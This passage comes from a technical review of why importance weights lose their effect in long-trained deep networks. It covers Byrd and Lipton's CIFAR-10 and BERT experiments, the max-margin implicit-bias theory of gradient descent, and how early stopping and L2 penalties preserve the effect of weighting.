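Joachims and colleagues trained for 1,000 epochs so that early stopping could not explain the result. The result still doesn't prove that weights keep working in a deep network. If the network is flexible enough to set $\pi$ separately for every logged guess, each term is smallest at $\pi=1$ when $\delta_i<\lambda$ and at $\pi=0$ when $\delta_i>\lambda$, so the best $\pi$ depends on the sign of $\delta_i-\lambda$ and not on $p_i$. The choice of $\lambda$ matters a great deal. With $\lambda=0$, correct guesses contribute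 nothing and the network learns only to avoid the logged mistakes. In the experiment, it did worse than the old system. Joachims and colleagues did not train a network with all the $p_i$ set equal, so their results don't show how much the probabilities contributed.

There were other hints that weights might be unnecessary. Byrd and Lipton mention an imitation-learning algorithm by Kostrikov and colleagues that should have needed importance sampling, but its designers left it out because the algorithm worked without it. However, *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks* (2017) compared the common remedies for unequal classes and found that oversampling, which repeats examples of the rare classes, was the best in almost every setting. This suggests that weights can help, because repeating an example five times gives it the same total influence on the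 average loss as a weight of 5.

### Networks that fit random labels

The doubt came from work on a different question, why large networks generalise at all. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10 after replacing every label with a random one, so the labels had no connection to the pictures. An Inception network with 1.65 million parameters, about 33 for each of the 50,000 training images, still reached 100% training accuracy. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing among ten classes would give. The same architecture trained on the true labels also reached 100% on the training set, and between 86% and 89% on the test set. On ImageNet, which has over a million images and 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.2% of the random labels without retuning.

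Networks took only a small constant factor longer to fit noise than to fit the real labels. Regularisation usually did not prevent this, although AlexNet, an older network, failed to converge on random labels when Zhang and colleagues added an L2 penalty.

They also prove that a network with a single hidden layer and $2n+d$ parameters can fit any labels on $n$ distinct inputs with $d$ features each. For CIFAR-10, that is 103,072 parameters, a sixteenth of what the Inception network has. The construction is short enough to give here. Take the network

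$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j \max(a\cdot x-b_j,\,0)$$

We can choose a direction $a$ for which the numbers $z_i=a\cdot x_i$ are all different, and sort the examples by $z_i$. We then put $b_1$ just below $z_1$ and each later $b_j$ between $z_{j-1}$ and $z_j$. The first example now gives a nonzero value only in the first term of the sum, the second only in the first two terms, and so on. We can therefore set $c_1$ to fit the first label, then $c_2$ to fit the second without changing the fit to the first, continuing to the last label. This procedure doesn't use the importance weights, so the finished network has zero squared error whatever the weights are.

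But many different networks fit the same training set perfectly, and they can classify new images differently. The proof doesn't establish which one stochastic gradient descent will find, or whether importance weights could change that, so researchers had to train networks to find out.

### Cats against dogs, with weights up to 256:1

Byrd and Lipton had reason to expect that weights would have little lasting effect on a deep network's decision boundary. Earlier work had proved that, for linear classifiers on separable data, gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss approaches the max-margin classifier, which depends on the positions of the training points and not on their weights. Byrd and Lipton first tested this on 1,024 points in the plane that a straight line can separate. Logistic regression (a linear model trained with cross-entropy) and a network with 64 hidden units both learned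 different boundaries for different weights at first, but similar ones after 10,000 epochs.

Their main experiment used the 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs in the CIFAR-10 training set. The classifier was an ordinary convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, with five convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. They trained it for 1,000 epochs in batches of 16, or 625,000 updates. In each run they either multiplied the loss on one class by a factor between 1/2 and 1/256 or left both classes unweighted. They tested 17 weightings in all, each with nine random seeds.

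They recorded the share of images that the network labelled "dog" among the cat and dog test images, test images from the other eight classes, and random noise. Early in training, this share followed the weights. The curves for the different weightings then slowly converged, and after 1,000 epochs the share had no clear relation to the weights on any of the three sets. By then, the networks labelled almost all noise images "cat", whatever the weights. The convergence began long after the networks had reached perfect training accuracy and took longest for the most extreme weights.

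Two networks can label the same share of images as dogs and still disagree about which images are dogs, so Byrd and Lipton also compared the predictions image by image. They took a majority vote over the nine seeds for each of the 17 weightings, and on average 82% of these votes agreed on the label of a test image. Among single networks trained with the same weighting but different seeds, 78% agreed. On images from the other eight classes, the figures were 74% and 71%.

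The comparison is only approximate, because a vote over nine runs averages out some of the randomness in a single run. One would often expect votes to agree more than single networks do, even if the weights still had some effect. Agreement by chance is also well above zero. If agreement means the share of models on the majority side, 17 coin flips would score about 60% and nine about 64%. The results do rule out a large effect. Changing the weights from 1:256 to 256:1 altered the labels about as much as changing the random seed, which is a surprisingly small effect for weights of that size.

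However, the classes in this experiment were balanced in both training and test data, so the weights were arbitrary and a good method did not need to follow them. A sceptic could also argue that each image determines its label, so the ideal classifier is the same under every weighting. Shimodaira's result for correct models would then imply that weighting has no effect, with or without deep learning.

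### Cases where the weights should have mattered

Byrd and Lipton's most telling experiment tested a case where, in theory, weighting should change the best classifier. They flipped the labels of 5% of the training images in each class, so an image that looks like a dog is labelled "dog" with probability 0.95 and "cat" with probability 0.05. If the weighting favours cats by a factor $r$, answering "dog" for that image has an expected weighted error of $0.05r$, and answering "cat" has one of 0.95. Once $r$ exceeds 19, the classifier with the lowest weighted risk calls everything a cat. But the weights had no meaningful effect on the share of images that the trained networks assigned to each class. The networks could fit the flipped labels as easily as the true ones, so the training set was still separable.

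In a second test, Byrd and Lipton copied the label-shift set-up of Lipton and colleagues on all ten classes of CIFAR-10. They gave one class a weight of $\rho$ and each of the other nine a weight of $(1-\rho)/9$, with $\rho$ at 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9, and averaged the per-class test accuracies with the same weights. This imitates a test set in which the chosen class makes up a share $\rho$ of the images. They used a small fully connected network, a type that Zhang and colleagues found classifies only about half of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. This left a lot of room for weighting to raise the score, since at $\rho=0.9$ a classifier that always predicts the chosen class scores 90%.

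Weighting helped early in training, but the benefit then faded. Some networks took up to 200 epochs to settle, whereas Lipton and colleagues had trained for only 10. Both results can be right, because the earlier experiment stopped while the weights were still having an effect. As the benefit fades, test accuracy under a shift can fall even while the network gets better at telling the classes apart.

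The third test dealt with class imbalance, probably the most common reason for using weights in practice. Byrd and Lipton discarded some of the cat images or some of the dog images, then reduced the weight of the other class by the same factor. This is the standard correction for a balanced test set, but the networks still assigned too many images to the larger class, including images of ships or frogs and images of pure noise.

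Subsampling, by contrast, changed what the networks learned, because the imbalance it created appeared in their predictions and persisted. Byrd and Lipton suggest that it could replace weighting when the training set is large enough to spare the examples. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because they used subsampling to create an imbalance and did not measure how much accuracy it recovers when used to correct one.

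### Training length, optimisers and regularisation

The pattern also appeared with cars and trucks instead of cats and dogs, and with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. The proof for linear classifiers does not cover Adam. Byrd and Lipton repeated the main experiment with different random seeds, but not these two checks.

Byrd and Lipton also tested BERT, a language model that Google trained on a large body of text. They fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on labelled examples, to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, using a paraphrase collection from Microsoft Research. All their classifiers reached test accuracies between 78% and 85%. The share of pairs that the models classified as paraphrases eventually became stable across weightings, but with extreme weights this took more than 100 epochs. People normally fine-tune BERT for three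 or four epochs, so the finding that the effect of weights fades is mostly irrelevant to them because they would stop long before it happened.

Adding an L2 penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 preserved some of the importance weights' effect on the final predictions, but dropout, which sets a random half of the hidden units to zero at each training step, did not. Unlike dropout, the L2 penalty discourages large parameters, and Byrd and Lipton believe this stops training from approaching the max-margin solution.

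Byrd and Lipton did not think L2 regularisation solved the problem, because the effect of the importance weights now depended on the penalty coefficient, which people choose for other reasons. The same was true of kernel ridge regression, but its users needed a penalty anyway, whereas a deep network can generalise well without one. Byrd and Lipton offered no principled way to choose the coefficient, or the stopping time, to get the intended correction.

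Most image classifiers of the time used batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs to a common mean and spread within each batch. When Byrd and Lipton repeated the cat-and-dog experiment with a residual network, in which shortcuts carry signals past groups of layers, the importance weights still affected the predictions after 1,000 epochs. When they removed batch normalisation, the effect faded as it had in the plain convolutional network. The parameters of the last layer grew large even with batch normalisation, so it did not seem to work like an L2 penalty, which keeps parameters small. Byrd and Lipton did not explain why it preserved the effect of the weights.

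Later theory has made some progress on what batch normalisation does, though not on this question. *The Implicit Bias of Batch Normalization in Linear Models* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2023) proves that a linear classifier converges to the max-margin solution without batch normalisation, but to a solution in which every training example has the same margin with it. It isn't obvious how importance weights would affect the equal-margin solution either, and the proof covers linear models and a simple two-layer linear network, not the residual network used in the experiment.

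### How far the experiments reach

Byrd and Lipton set the weights by hand and gave every example in a class the same one. This rules out estimation error, but their results don't directly cover weights that vary between inputs, as they do under covariate shift. The data sets were small by the standards of deep learning, with 10,000 images in the main experiment. The effect of the weights vanished only when training ran for hundreds of epochs without an L2 penalty or batch normalisation. Many practitioners used at least one of these, or stopped earlier.

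Direct replications are scarce. Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the main experiment with the same convolutional network, three seeds per setting, 500 epochs and weights up to 128:1. The optimiser differed slightly, using momentum and a lower learning rate. By about epoch 230, the networks under every weighting labelled half of the cat and dog test images as dogs, which is the correct share. They also labelled about 30% of the images from other classes as dogs, but almost none of the noise images. Dropout again made no difference, and the L2 penalty again preserved some of the effect of weighting.

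Vo discarded cats or dogs to create class ratios of up to 16:1, and weighting failed to correct the predictions with or without the L2 penalty. If this finding holds up, it weakens the most practical reading of Byrd and Lipton's L2 result, since people most want weights to work on imbalanced data. Vo suspects that the varying size of the training sets may be responsible and asks for more experiments. The experiment used three seeds and a single penalty strength of 0.001, so it is too early to conclude much from it.

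Vo also ran logistic regression and a small network on two interlocking crescents of points, which no straight line can separate. After 10,000 epochs, the linear boundary still depended on the weights, and at 10:1 it misclassified some points of the class with the lower weight to keep the other class on the correct side. The network separated the crescents completely under every weighting. But when Vo made the crescents imbalanced by 10 to 1, weighting improved both models, and the unweighted network was still misclassifying the rarer class at the end of training. Vo's learning rate on the toy data was around 0.0001, against 0.045 in the original, so this apparent exception may have arisen because the unweighted network had not finished fitting its training data.

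The new part of Vo's study is a test of covariate shift. Vo merged cats and dogs into a class "animal" and cars and trucks into a class "vehicle", then changed the proportions within each class between training and test. Each image keeps its label, so only the input distribution shifts, and the weights can be calculated from the known proportions. Vo trained one network with weights, one without, and one on data with no shift. All three scored around 50.3% on the validation images, which is chance for two classes. Vo attributes this to the variety within each merged class, but a fault in the set-up seems likelier, since similar networks tell cats from dogs more than 80% of the time. Because even the network trained without shift failed to generalize, the test can't show whether weighting helps under covariate shift.

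## Why do weights stop mattering once every training example is fitted?

A model that already classifies every training example correctly can still lower its cross-entropy loss, and the way it does so gradually removes the effect of the importance weights. This is easiest to show for a linear classifier on separable data, meaning that some linear classifier gets every example right. Let the labels be +1 and −1, and let the model give each input a score $f(x)=\theta\cdot x$ and predict its sign. The margin of a training example, $m_i = y_i f(x_i)$, is positive if the prediction is right and grows as the example moves further onto the correct side. With two classes, the cross-entropy of one example is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. At large margins this is close to the simpler exponential loss $e^{-m}$ (0.00672 versus 0.00674 at a margin of 5), so the two losses give the same behaviour late in training.

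### The parameters grow without limit

Suppose some setting of the parameters separates the data. Doubling every parameter doubles every margin, which lowers the loss on every example without moving the boundary. Since the parameters can always be doubled again, no finite setting minimises the loss, and gradient descent can only approach zero loss by making the parameters ever larger. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that it does so, and worked out what happens to the direction $\theta/\lVert\theta\rVert$, which is all that the predictions depend on.

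Each step of gradient descent adds up the training inputs (with their signs flipped for class −1), and multiplies each by its weight and, for the exponential loss, by $e^{-m_i}$. This product $w_i e^{-m_i}$ is the pull of an example on the parameters. Take one example with margin 1 and weight 1, and another with margin 3 and weight 8, and scale up the parameters:

| Parameters multiplied by | Pull of the first example | Pull of the second example |
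|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0000024 |

At first the weight of 8 makes up for the larger margin. But it is a fixed factor, while the ratio between the two exponentials grows without bound, so eventually only the examples with the smallest margins have any noticeable pull. These examples are the support vectors. The parameters end up as a sum of support vectors with non-negative coefficients, and this is the optimality condition of the problem

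$$\min_\theta \lVert\theta\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i \ge 1 \text{ for every } i$$

whose solution is the max-margin classifier. Soudry and colleagues prove that gradient descent tends to its direction from any starting point and with any sufficiently small learning rate. They treat an intercept as one more parameter, attached to an input that always equals 1. The limit therefore keeps the intercept small too, and can differ somewhat from the textbook support vector machine, which leaves the intercept out of the penalty.

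### Copies of a point do not move the boundary

Giving an example a weight of 3 is equivalent to putting three copies of it in the training set, as in oversampling. The max-margin problem has one condition per example, and repeating a condition doesn't change the solution. Gradient descent therefore converges toward the same classifier on the enlarged data set as on the original. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022) give this argument for whole-number weights in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* It also covers fractional weights, because multiplying all the weights by the same constant only rescales the loss, which has the same effect as changing the learning rate. In the example with 90 A's and 10 B's, weights of 0.556 and 5 are equivalent to weights of 1 and 9, or nine copies of every B.

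For arbitrary weights there is a short inequality, which Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, adapt from earlier work. Let all the weights lie between $c_1$ and $c_2$, both positive, and let $\gamma$ be the largest smallest-margin that parameters of length 1 can achieve. Among all parameters of length at most $B$, pick those with the lowest weighted exponential loss, and call their smallest margin $m_{\min}$. The example with that margin alone contributes at least $c_1 e^{-m_{\min}}$. The max-margin direction, stretched to length $B$, has a total loss of at most $N c_2 e^{-B\gamma}$ on $N$ examples. Since the chosen parameters do at least as well,

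$$c_1 e^{-m_{\min}} \le N c_2 e^{-B\gamma}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{m_{\min}}{B} \ge \gamma - \frac{1}{B}\log\frac{N c_2}{c_1}$$

As $B$ grows, the shortfall in the margin goes to zero for any positive weights. The max-margin direction is unique, so the chosen direction approaches it.

The weights enter only through a logarithm. With 10,000 examples and weights of up to 256:1, the logarithm is 14.8, compared with 9.2 for equal weights. The inequality applies to the best parameters of a given length, which gradient descent doesn't compute. Ji and colleagues proved separately that the direction of gradient descent's parameters has the same limit, and Baek and colleagues build on that theorem.

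### Two points, worked out in full

With two training points, one can solve the whole course of training by hand. Put a point of class + at $x=1$ with weight 8 and a point of class − at $x=-1$ with weight 1. The model is $f(x)=ax+b$, so the margins are $m_+ = a+b$ and $m_- = a-b$, and the loss is

$$L = 8e^{-(a+b)} + e^{-(a-b)}$$

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and $t$ measures training time. It gives

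$$\frac{da}{dt} = 8e^{-m_+} + e^{-m_-}, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = 8e^{-m_+} - e^{-m_-}$$

Adding and subtracting the two equations separates the margins:

$$\frac{dm_+}{dt} = 16e^{-m_+}, \qquad \frac{dm_-}{dt} = 2e^{-m_-}$$

Starting from $a=b=0$, the solutions are $m_+ = \log(1+16t)$ and $m_- = \log(1+2t)$. The boundary is where $ax+b=0$, at

$$x = -\frac{b}{a} = -\frac{m_+ - m_-}{m_+ + m_-}$$

| Time $t$ | Margin of the + point | Margin of the − point | Boundary |
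|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.83 | 1.10 | −0.44 |
| 10 | 5.08 | 3.04 | −0.25 |
| 1,000 | 9.68 | 7.60 | −0.12 |
| 1,000,000 | 16.59 | 14.51 | −0.07 |

With equal weights, the boundary would sit at 0, the max-margin position, from the start. With a weight of 8 on the + class, it starts much closer to the − point, which gives the + class more room, and then slowly moves back toward 0.

The difference between the two margins rises to $\log 8 \approx 2.08$ and stays there. Because $8e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\log 8)}$, a weight of 8 acts like a fixed deduction of 2.08 from the margin, and training compensates by making that margin 2.08 larger than it would otherwise be. But both margins keep growing, to 10, 16 and more, so the difference becomes small relative to them and the weights' effect on the boundary shrinks toward zero.

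The effects of larger weights take longer to fade. With a weight of 256 instead of 8, the boundary reaches −0.25 at about $t=2{,}000$ rather than $t=10$. This fits what Byrd and Lipton saw in their networks, where the effects of the most extreme weights also took the longest to fade.

### How slowly the effect fades

Soudry and colleagues prove that the training loss falls like $1/t$, but that the direction of the parameters approaches its limit only like $1/\log t$ on almost all data sets. Halving a gap that shrinks like $1/\log t$ requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million. In the two-point example, the boundary gets within 0.01 of the max-margin position at about $t = 10^{44}$.

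"The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data" reports that a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 without regularisation kept changing slowly after it had fitted every training image. The network made no training errors by epoch 2,000. Between then and epoch 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.0001 to 0.00003 and the norm of the last layer's parameters grew from 25.9 to 27.5. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, the validation error fell slightly, from 9.1% to 8.9%, but the validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18, because the loss on images that the network still gets wrong grows along with the parameters.

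The drift is slow because the gradient shrinks together with the loss, so a constant learning rate produces ever smaller steps. Dividing each step by the current loss speeds up the drift. In the two-point example, the boundary is then at about $-1.04/s$ after time $s$, and comes within 0.01 of the limit at $s \approx 104$. The related-work section of *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) lists the general result that dividing by the size of the gradient improves the margin's convergence rate from $1/\log t$ to $1/t$.

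Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, trained networks to classify handwritten digits using either a constant learning rate or one that rose as the loss fell. After 10,000 epochs, the margin relative to the size of the parameters was about 0.00018 with the constant rate and 0.0012 with the rising one. Changing the learning-rate schedule can therefore shorten or lengthen the period in which the importance weights still shift the boundary, even when the data and the weights stay the same.

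The choice of optimiser can also change the limit. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of how large that parameter's gradients are, usually with a small constant added to the divisor for numerical stability. According to the same 2026 summary, Adam with this constant tends to the ordinary max-margin classifier. Without it, Adam tends to the classifier with the largest margin when the size of the parameters is measured by the largest absolute value among them. Duplicating a training point moves neither boundary. This helps explain why Byrd and Lipton found the same fading with Adam, although the result without the constant is for training on all examples at once and they used small batches. Baek and colleagues show that when Adam processes one example at a time, without the constant, the limit depends on the data set. Plain gradient descent is more robust because its limit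 is the same for any batch size.

### Which weights speed things up

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, set out to explain Byrd and Lipton's results. For linear models on separable data, they prove that weighting leaves both the limit and the $1/\log t$ rate unchanged, and that the weights affect only the constant in front:

$$\left\lVert\frac{\theta(t)}{\lVert\theta(t)\rVert} - \theta^*\right\rVert \lesssim \frac{\log n + D_{KL}(p^*\,\Vert\,w) + M}{\gamma^*\,\log t}$$

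Here $\theta^*$ is the max-margin direction, $\gamma^*$ is its margin, $M$ limits how large or small the weights can be, and $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor. The numbers $p^*$ are the shares in which the training examples combine to form $\theta^*$, so only support vectors have a share above zero. The shares add up to 1, and the weights $w$ are rescaled to do the same. The Kullback-Leibler term is $\sum_i p_i^*\log(p_i^*/w_i)$, which is zero when the weights equal the shares and grows as they differ more.

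In the two-point example, both points are support vectors with a share of one half, so the term is zero with equal weights and 0.46 with weights of 8 and 1. In a data set with 100 examples and two equally important support vectors, equal weights give a term of $\log 50 \approx 3.9$, and putting nearly all the weight on the two support vectors brings it close to zero. Gradient descent reaches the max-margin classifier fastest with weights that favour the examples nearest the boundary. These weights have no particular connection with the test distribution, which importance weights are supposed to represent.

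The bound is an upper limit, so it alone doesn't prove that weights with a smaller term speed up convergence. In experiments on small synthetic data sets, Xu and colleagues found that weighting by the inverse of the margin did speed it up. They also had a second model learn the weights during training. Early on, the learned weights were related to how hard each example was to classify, but they all drifted towards the same constant as training continued.

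Their bound on the test error supports the same conclusion. It includes a penalty for the shift that grows with the second moment of the density ratio, which the guarantees of Cortes and colleagues also depend on. This penalty depends on the two distributions and not on the training weights. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, the weights affect the bound only through the margin the network has reached when training stops.

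### Examples that the model cannot fit

Everything so far depends on the data being separable. Suppose two training examples have the same input but opposite labels, with weight 8 on the positive one and 1 on the negative one. The model must get one of them wrong, whatever score $s$ it gives the input. The weighted loss is $8e^{-s}+e^{s}$, which has a finite minimum at $s=\tfrac12\log 8\approx 1.04$. If the weights were swapped, the minimum would be at −1.04 and the prediction would flip. Longer training only brings the score closer to the minimum, which depends on the weights.

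Xu and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear models. Any data set splits into a largest part that a linear classifier can separate and a remainder that it cannot. In the directions that the remainder's inputs span, the weighted loss has a single finite minimum, which depends on the weights, and gradient descent approaches it at a rate of about $\log^2 t/t$. In the other directions, the parameters grow without limit towards a max-margin solution, as before. They describe the weights as setting an intercept, which shifts the boundary within the part of the space that the model cannot separate.

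When a model cannot fit every training example, the weights influence which errors remain. Weighting worked this way for the linear models of the 2000s, which is why Vo's linear classifier still followed its weights on the two crescents. Byrd and Lipton's networks could fit each image with a flipped label separately, so the noisy labels left no training errors for the weights to influence.

### Squared loss: only one solution within reach

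The squared loss has a finite minimum, so the argument about growing parameters doesn't apply. Weights lose their effect all the same, for a simpler reason. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, start from the update of a linear model with more features than training examples:

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,(f(x_i)-y_i)\,x_i$$

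where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Each step is a combination of the training inputs, whatever the weights are. The total movement away from the starting point therefore always stays within the span of those inputs, meaning the set of all their combinations. If the $n$ inputs are linearly independent, the span has $n$ dimensions, and fitting the training set exactly imposes $n$ equations. Exactly one point in the span satisfies them all.

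A linear model trained by gradient descent from zero on the inputs $x_1=(1,0,1)$ with label 1 and $x_2=(0,1,1)$ with label −1 can only reach parameters of the form $\alpha x_1+\beta x_2 = (\alpha,\beta,\alpha+\beta)$. Fitting both labels requires $2\alpha+\beta=1$ and $\alpha+2\beta=-1$, so $\alpha=1$, $\beta=-1$ and the parameters are $(1,-1,0)$. Other parameters also fit the data, such as $(0,-2,1)$, but gradient descent from zero cannot reach them under any weighting. The importance weights appear in neither equation, just as they dropped out of kernel ridge regression when the penalty was zero.

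The weights' effect also fades much faster than with cross-entropy. With a single training example, every step multiplies the error by $1-\eta w\lVert x\rVert^2$, so the error shrinks geometrically and the weight affects only how fast it shrinks.

Zhai and colleagues checked the theorem on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, using a linear model with 784 parameters. They trained it unweighted, with importance weights that balanced the two digits, and with group distributionally robust optimisation, which repeatedly raises the weight of whichever group has the higher loss. All three runs converged to the same parameters.

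Zhai and colleagues then extend the result to very wide networks. In a sufficiently wide network, with suitable scaling, each parameter moves so little during training that the network behaves almost like a linear model whose features are the gradients of the initial network. The span argument applies to that linear model. They prove that with the squared loss, the weighted and unweighted networks give nearly the same output on any test input, with a difference of at most order $\text{width}^{-1/4}$. Making the network 16 times as wide halves this bound. The proof requires the last layer's parameters to start at zero, a condition they added after finding a flaw in the earlier proof they were building on.

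It is unclear how well this result applies to ordinary networks. Features hardly change in the wide-network regime, whereas practical networks learn their features from the data, a limitation Zhai and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem also assumes training for long enough without early stopping. Zhai and colleagues prove a related result for training with an L2 penalty, where weights can matter again if the penalty is strong enough.

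### Weights that change, and weights that reach zero

The duplication argument needs fixed weights, so it doesn't cover group distributionally robust optimisation, where the weights change throughout training. Zhai and colleagues prove that the weights still stop mattering in any method that multiplies the training losses by changing weights, provided that each weight converges to a positive limit. Under that condition, a linear model trained with the logistic loss still tends to the max-margin classifier, and one trained with the squared loss still reaches the same solution as unweighted training. Baek and colleagues can't assume that the weights converge, because on certain data sets Adam with a batch size of one acts like gradient descent with weights that vary from epoch to epoch. They show that the weights only need to stay between two positive bounds, as long as the training loss goes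 to zero and the learning rate follows a suitable schedule.

The lower bound is essential. Return to the two points, give the + point a weight of 1, and let the weight of the − point fall as $1/\sqrt{1+t}$. The margins become

$$m_+ = \log(1+2t), \qquad m_- = \log\left(1+4(\sqrt{1+t}-1)\right)$$

The second margin grows only half as fast as the first, since the logarithm of $\sqrt{t}$ is half that of $t$, so the boundary tends to $-\tfrac13$ instead of returning to 0. A weight that keeps shrinking can shift the boundary permanently because it reduces the margin by an amount that grows with the margin, whereas a fixed weight, however small, reduces it only by a constant.

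Giving a point zero weight removes it, which can change the final boundary. Suppose there is a negative point at −1 and there are positive points at +1 and +3. With any positive weights, the boundary ends up at 0, halfway between the nearest points of the two classes. Without the point at +1, it ends up at 1. At first, giving that point a weight of 0.001 has almost the same effect as removing it, because its pull is tiny. But the pulls of the other two points fall as their margins grow, and once they are down to about 0.001, the point at +1 starts to bring the boundary back towards 0.

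Subsampling, which discards examples at random from the larger class, removes some of those closest to the other class, so the max-margin boundary can move into the space they leave. Reducing the weights of the same examples leaves every constraint of the max-margin problem in place, so the boundary stays the same. Byrd and Lipton found that subsampling had a lasting effect on their networks' predictions and weighting did not, as one would expect from the linear theory.

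### How much of this carries over to deep networks

The proofs are complete for linear models and, with the squared loss, for extremely wide networks. They are incomplete for ordinary deep classifiers trained with cross-entropy, and the gap is larger than summaries of this literature often suggest.

Lyu and Li come closest, with a theorem about homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by $c$ multiplies the output by a fixed power of $c$. Networks built from fully connected or convolutional layers with the common ReLU activation, $\max(z,0)$, are homogeneous if they have no bias terms (the constants that layers usually add). Once the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly, a smoothed version of the margin, measured relative to the size of the parameters, never decreases from then on. The direction of the parameters tends towards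 points that satisfy the first-order optimality conditions of the max-margin problem.

For a linear model, those conditions single out the max-margin classifier. For a network, they can also hold at points that do not maximise the margin, just as a function's slope can be zero away from its peak. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, prove that fully connected networks of any depth reach the maximum margin if they have no activation functions. They also construct a training set on which a randomly initialised two-layer ReLU network has a positive probability of ending at a point that does not even locally maximise the margin. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends the theory to those two optimisers, and its guarantees still take the form of these first-order conditions.

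Giving an example a whole-number weight is equivalent to copying it, which adds no new condition to the problem, so the set of candidate endpoints stays the same. But a network may have many candidates. The weights influence early training, when the network fits some examples before others, and the theorem does not settle whether this can lead training to a different endpoint.

Xu and colleagues also show that if one adds a penalty on the size of a network's parameters and lets its strength go to zero, the parameters with the lowest weighted loss reach the largest possible margin, whatever the weights. Gradient descent may not find these parameters. Even if it does, classifiers with equal margins can have different boundaries. For example, on two training points at −1 and +1, the functions $f(x)=x$ and $g(x)=x+\tfrac12(1-x^2)$ give identical scores, −1 and +1, but the first has its boundary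 at 0 and the second at $1-\sqrt2\approx-0.41$. If a network can express both with parameters of the same size, we can't tell from the maximum margin which boundary it will have. Soudry and colleagues also note that nonlinear networks have many equivalent max-margin solutions, and expect gradient descent to have further biases that select among them.

With cross-entropy and no penalty, the parameters of a very wide network grow without limit and eventually move far from where they started. Zhai and colleagues point out that the network's gradients then grow too, and the linear approximation their proof rests on breaks down. Their result for wide classifiers therefore requires a penalty that keeps the parameters finite.

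Even where the limit is known, training may stop long before reaching it. Zhao and Thrampoulidis consider this perhaps the more important weakness of the max-margin explanation, since the bias appears only very late in training. None of the theorems covers the convolutional networks that Byrd and Lipton trained for 1,000 epochs. The linear theory gives a plausible mechanism for their results, but the evidence that it operates in such networks is experimental. The mechanism also depends on the exponential tail of cross-entropy. Wang and colleagues show that losses with a heavier tail have limits that do depend on the weights.

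## Why does weighting still help with early stopping or regularisation?

The limits in the previous section apply to unregularised training that continues forever. In practice, people often stop after a few epochs or add an L2 penalty. Either way, the training loss stays above zero, and the importance weights still affect how much of the remaining loss comes from each example.

### Early stopping and the order of learning

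Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a small convolutional network on four digits from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Two of the digits had 100 training images each and the other two had 10 each. Without weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 and the common digits from the rare ones by step 150. It could not tell the two rare digits apart until step 183, after more than 40 passes through the 220 images. With weights inversely proportional to class frequency, it classified all four digits about equally well by step 70. The pattern was the same on test images, where the unweighted network's accuracy on the rare digits began to rise only after step 100.

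With weighting, the network learned the rare digits sooner, though the unweighted network later caught up. The size of this early advantage depended on which digits were rare, since 0 and 1 are easier to tell apart than 2 and 3, but weighting sped up learning of the rare digits in every combination tested.

To explain the order, Zhao and Thrampoulidis replace the network with a model simple enough to solve. Each training image gets its own freely adjustable feature vector, a matrix of parameters turns these vectors into class scores, and training minimises the squared difference between the scores and the labels. The label matrix has one row per class and one column per image, with a 1 where the image belongs to the class and a 0 elsewhere. Subtracting 1/4 from every entry makes each column sum to zero.

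A singular value decomposition splits such a matrix into separate patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. With four classes there are three patterns, each a distinction the model has to learn: one common class against the other, the common classes against the rare ones, and one rare class against the other. A distinction that involves more images has a larger singular value. If each common class has $R$ times as many images as each rare class, the three values are in the proportion $\sqrt{R}$, $\sqrt{(R+1)/2}$ and 1.

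Suppose all parameters start at a tiny size $e^{-\delta}$. Early in training, the feature vectors and the classifier parameters for a pattern with singular value $\sigma$ each grow at a rate proportional to the other's size, so both grow like $e^{\sigma t}$ and reach full size at about $t = \delta/\sigma$. Learning time is therefore inversely proportional to the singular value, and the model learns the distinctions between rare classes last because few images support them.

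Weighting multiplies each growth rate by a factor that depends on the weights. Since the singular values grow with the square root of the class size, weights inversely proportional to the square root of class frequency nearly cancel the differences. For $R=10$, with time in units of $\delta$:

| Distinction | Relative singular value | Learning time, unweighted | Learning time, square-root weights |
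|---|---|---|---|
| Common class against common class | 3.16 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Common classes against rare classes | 2.35 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Rare class against rare class | 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Without weights, at an imbalance of 100 to 1, the last distinction takes ten times as long to learn as the first. With square-root weights, the slowest takes at most 41% longer than the fastest at any imbalance. Weighted and unweighted training end at the same solution, in which the scores equal the label matrix.

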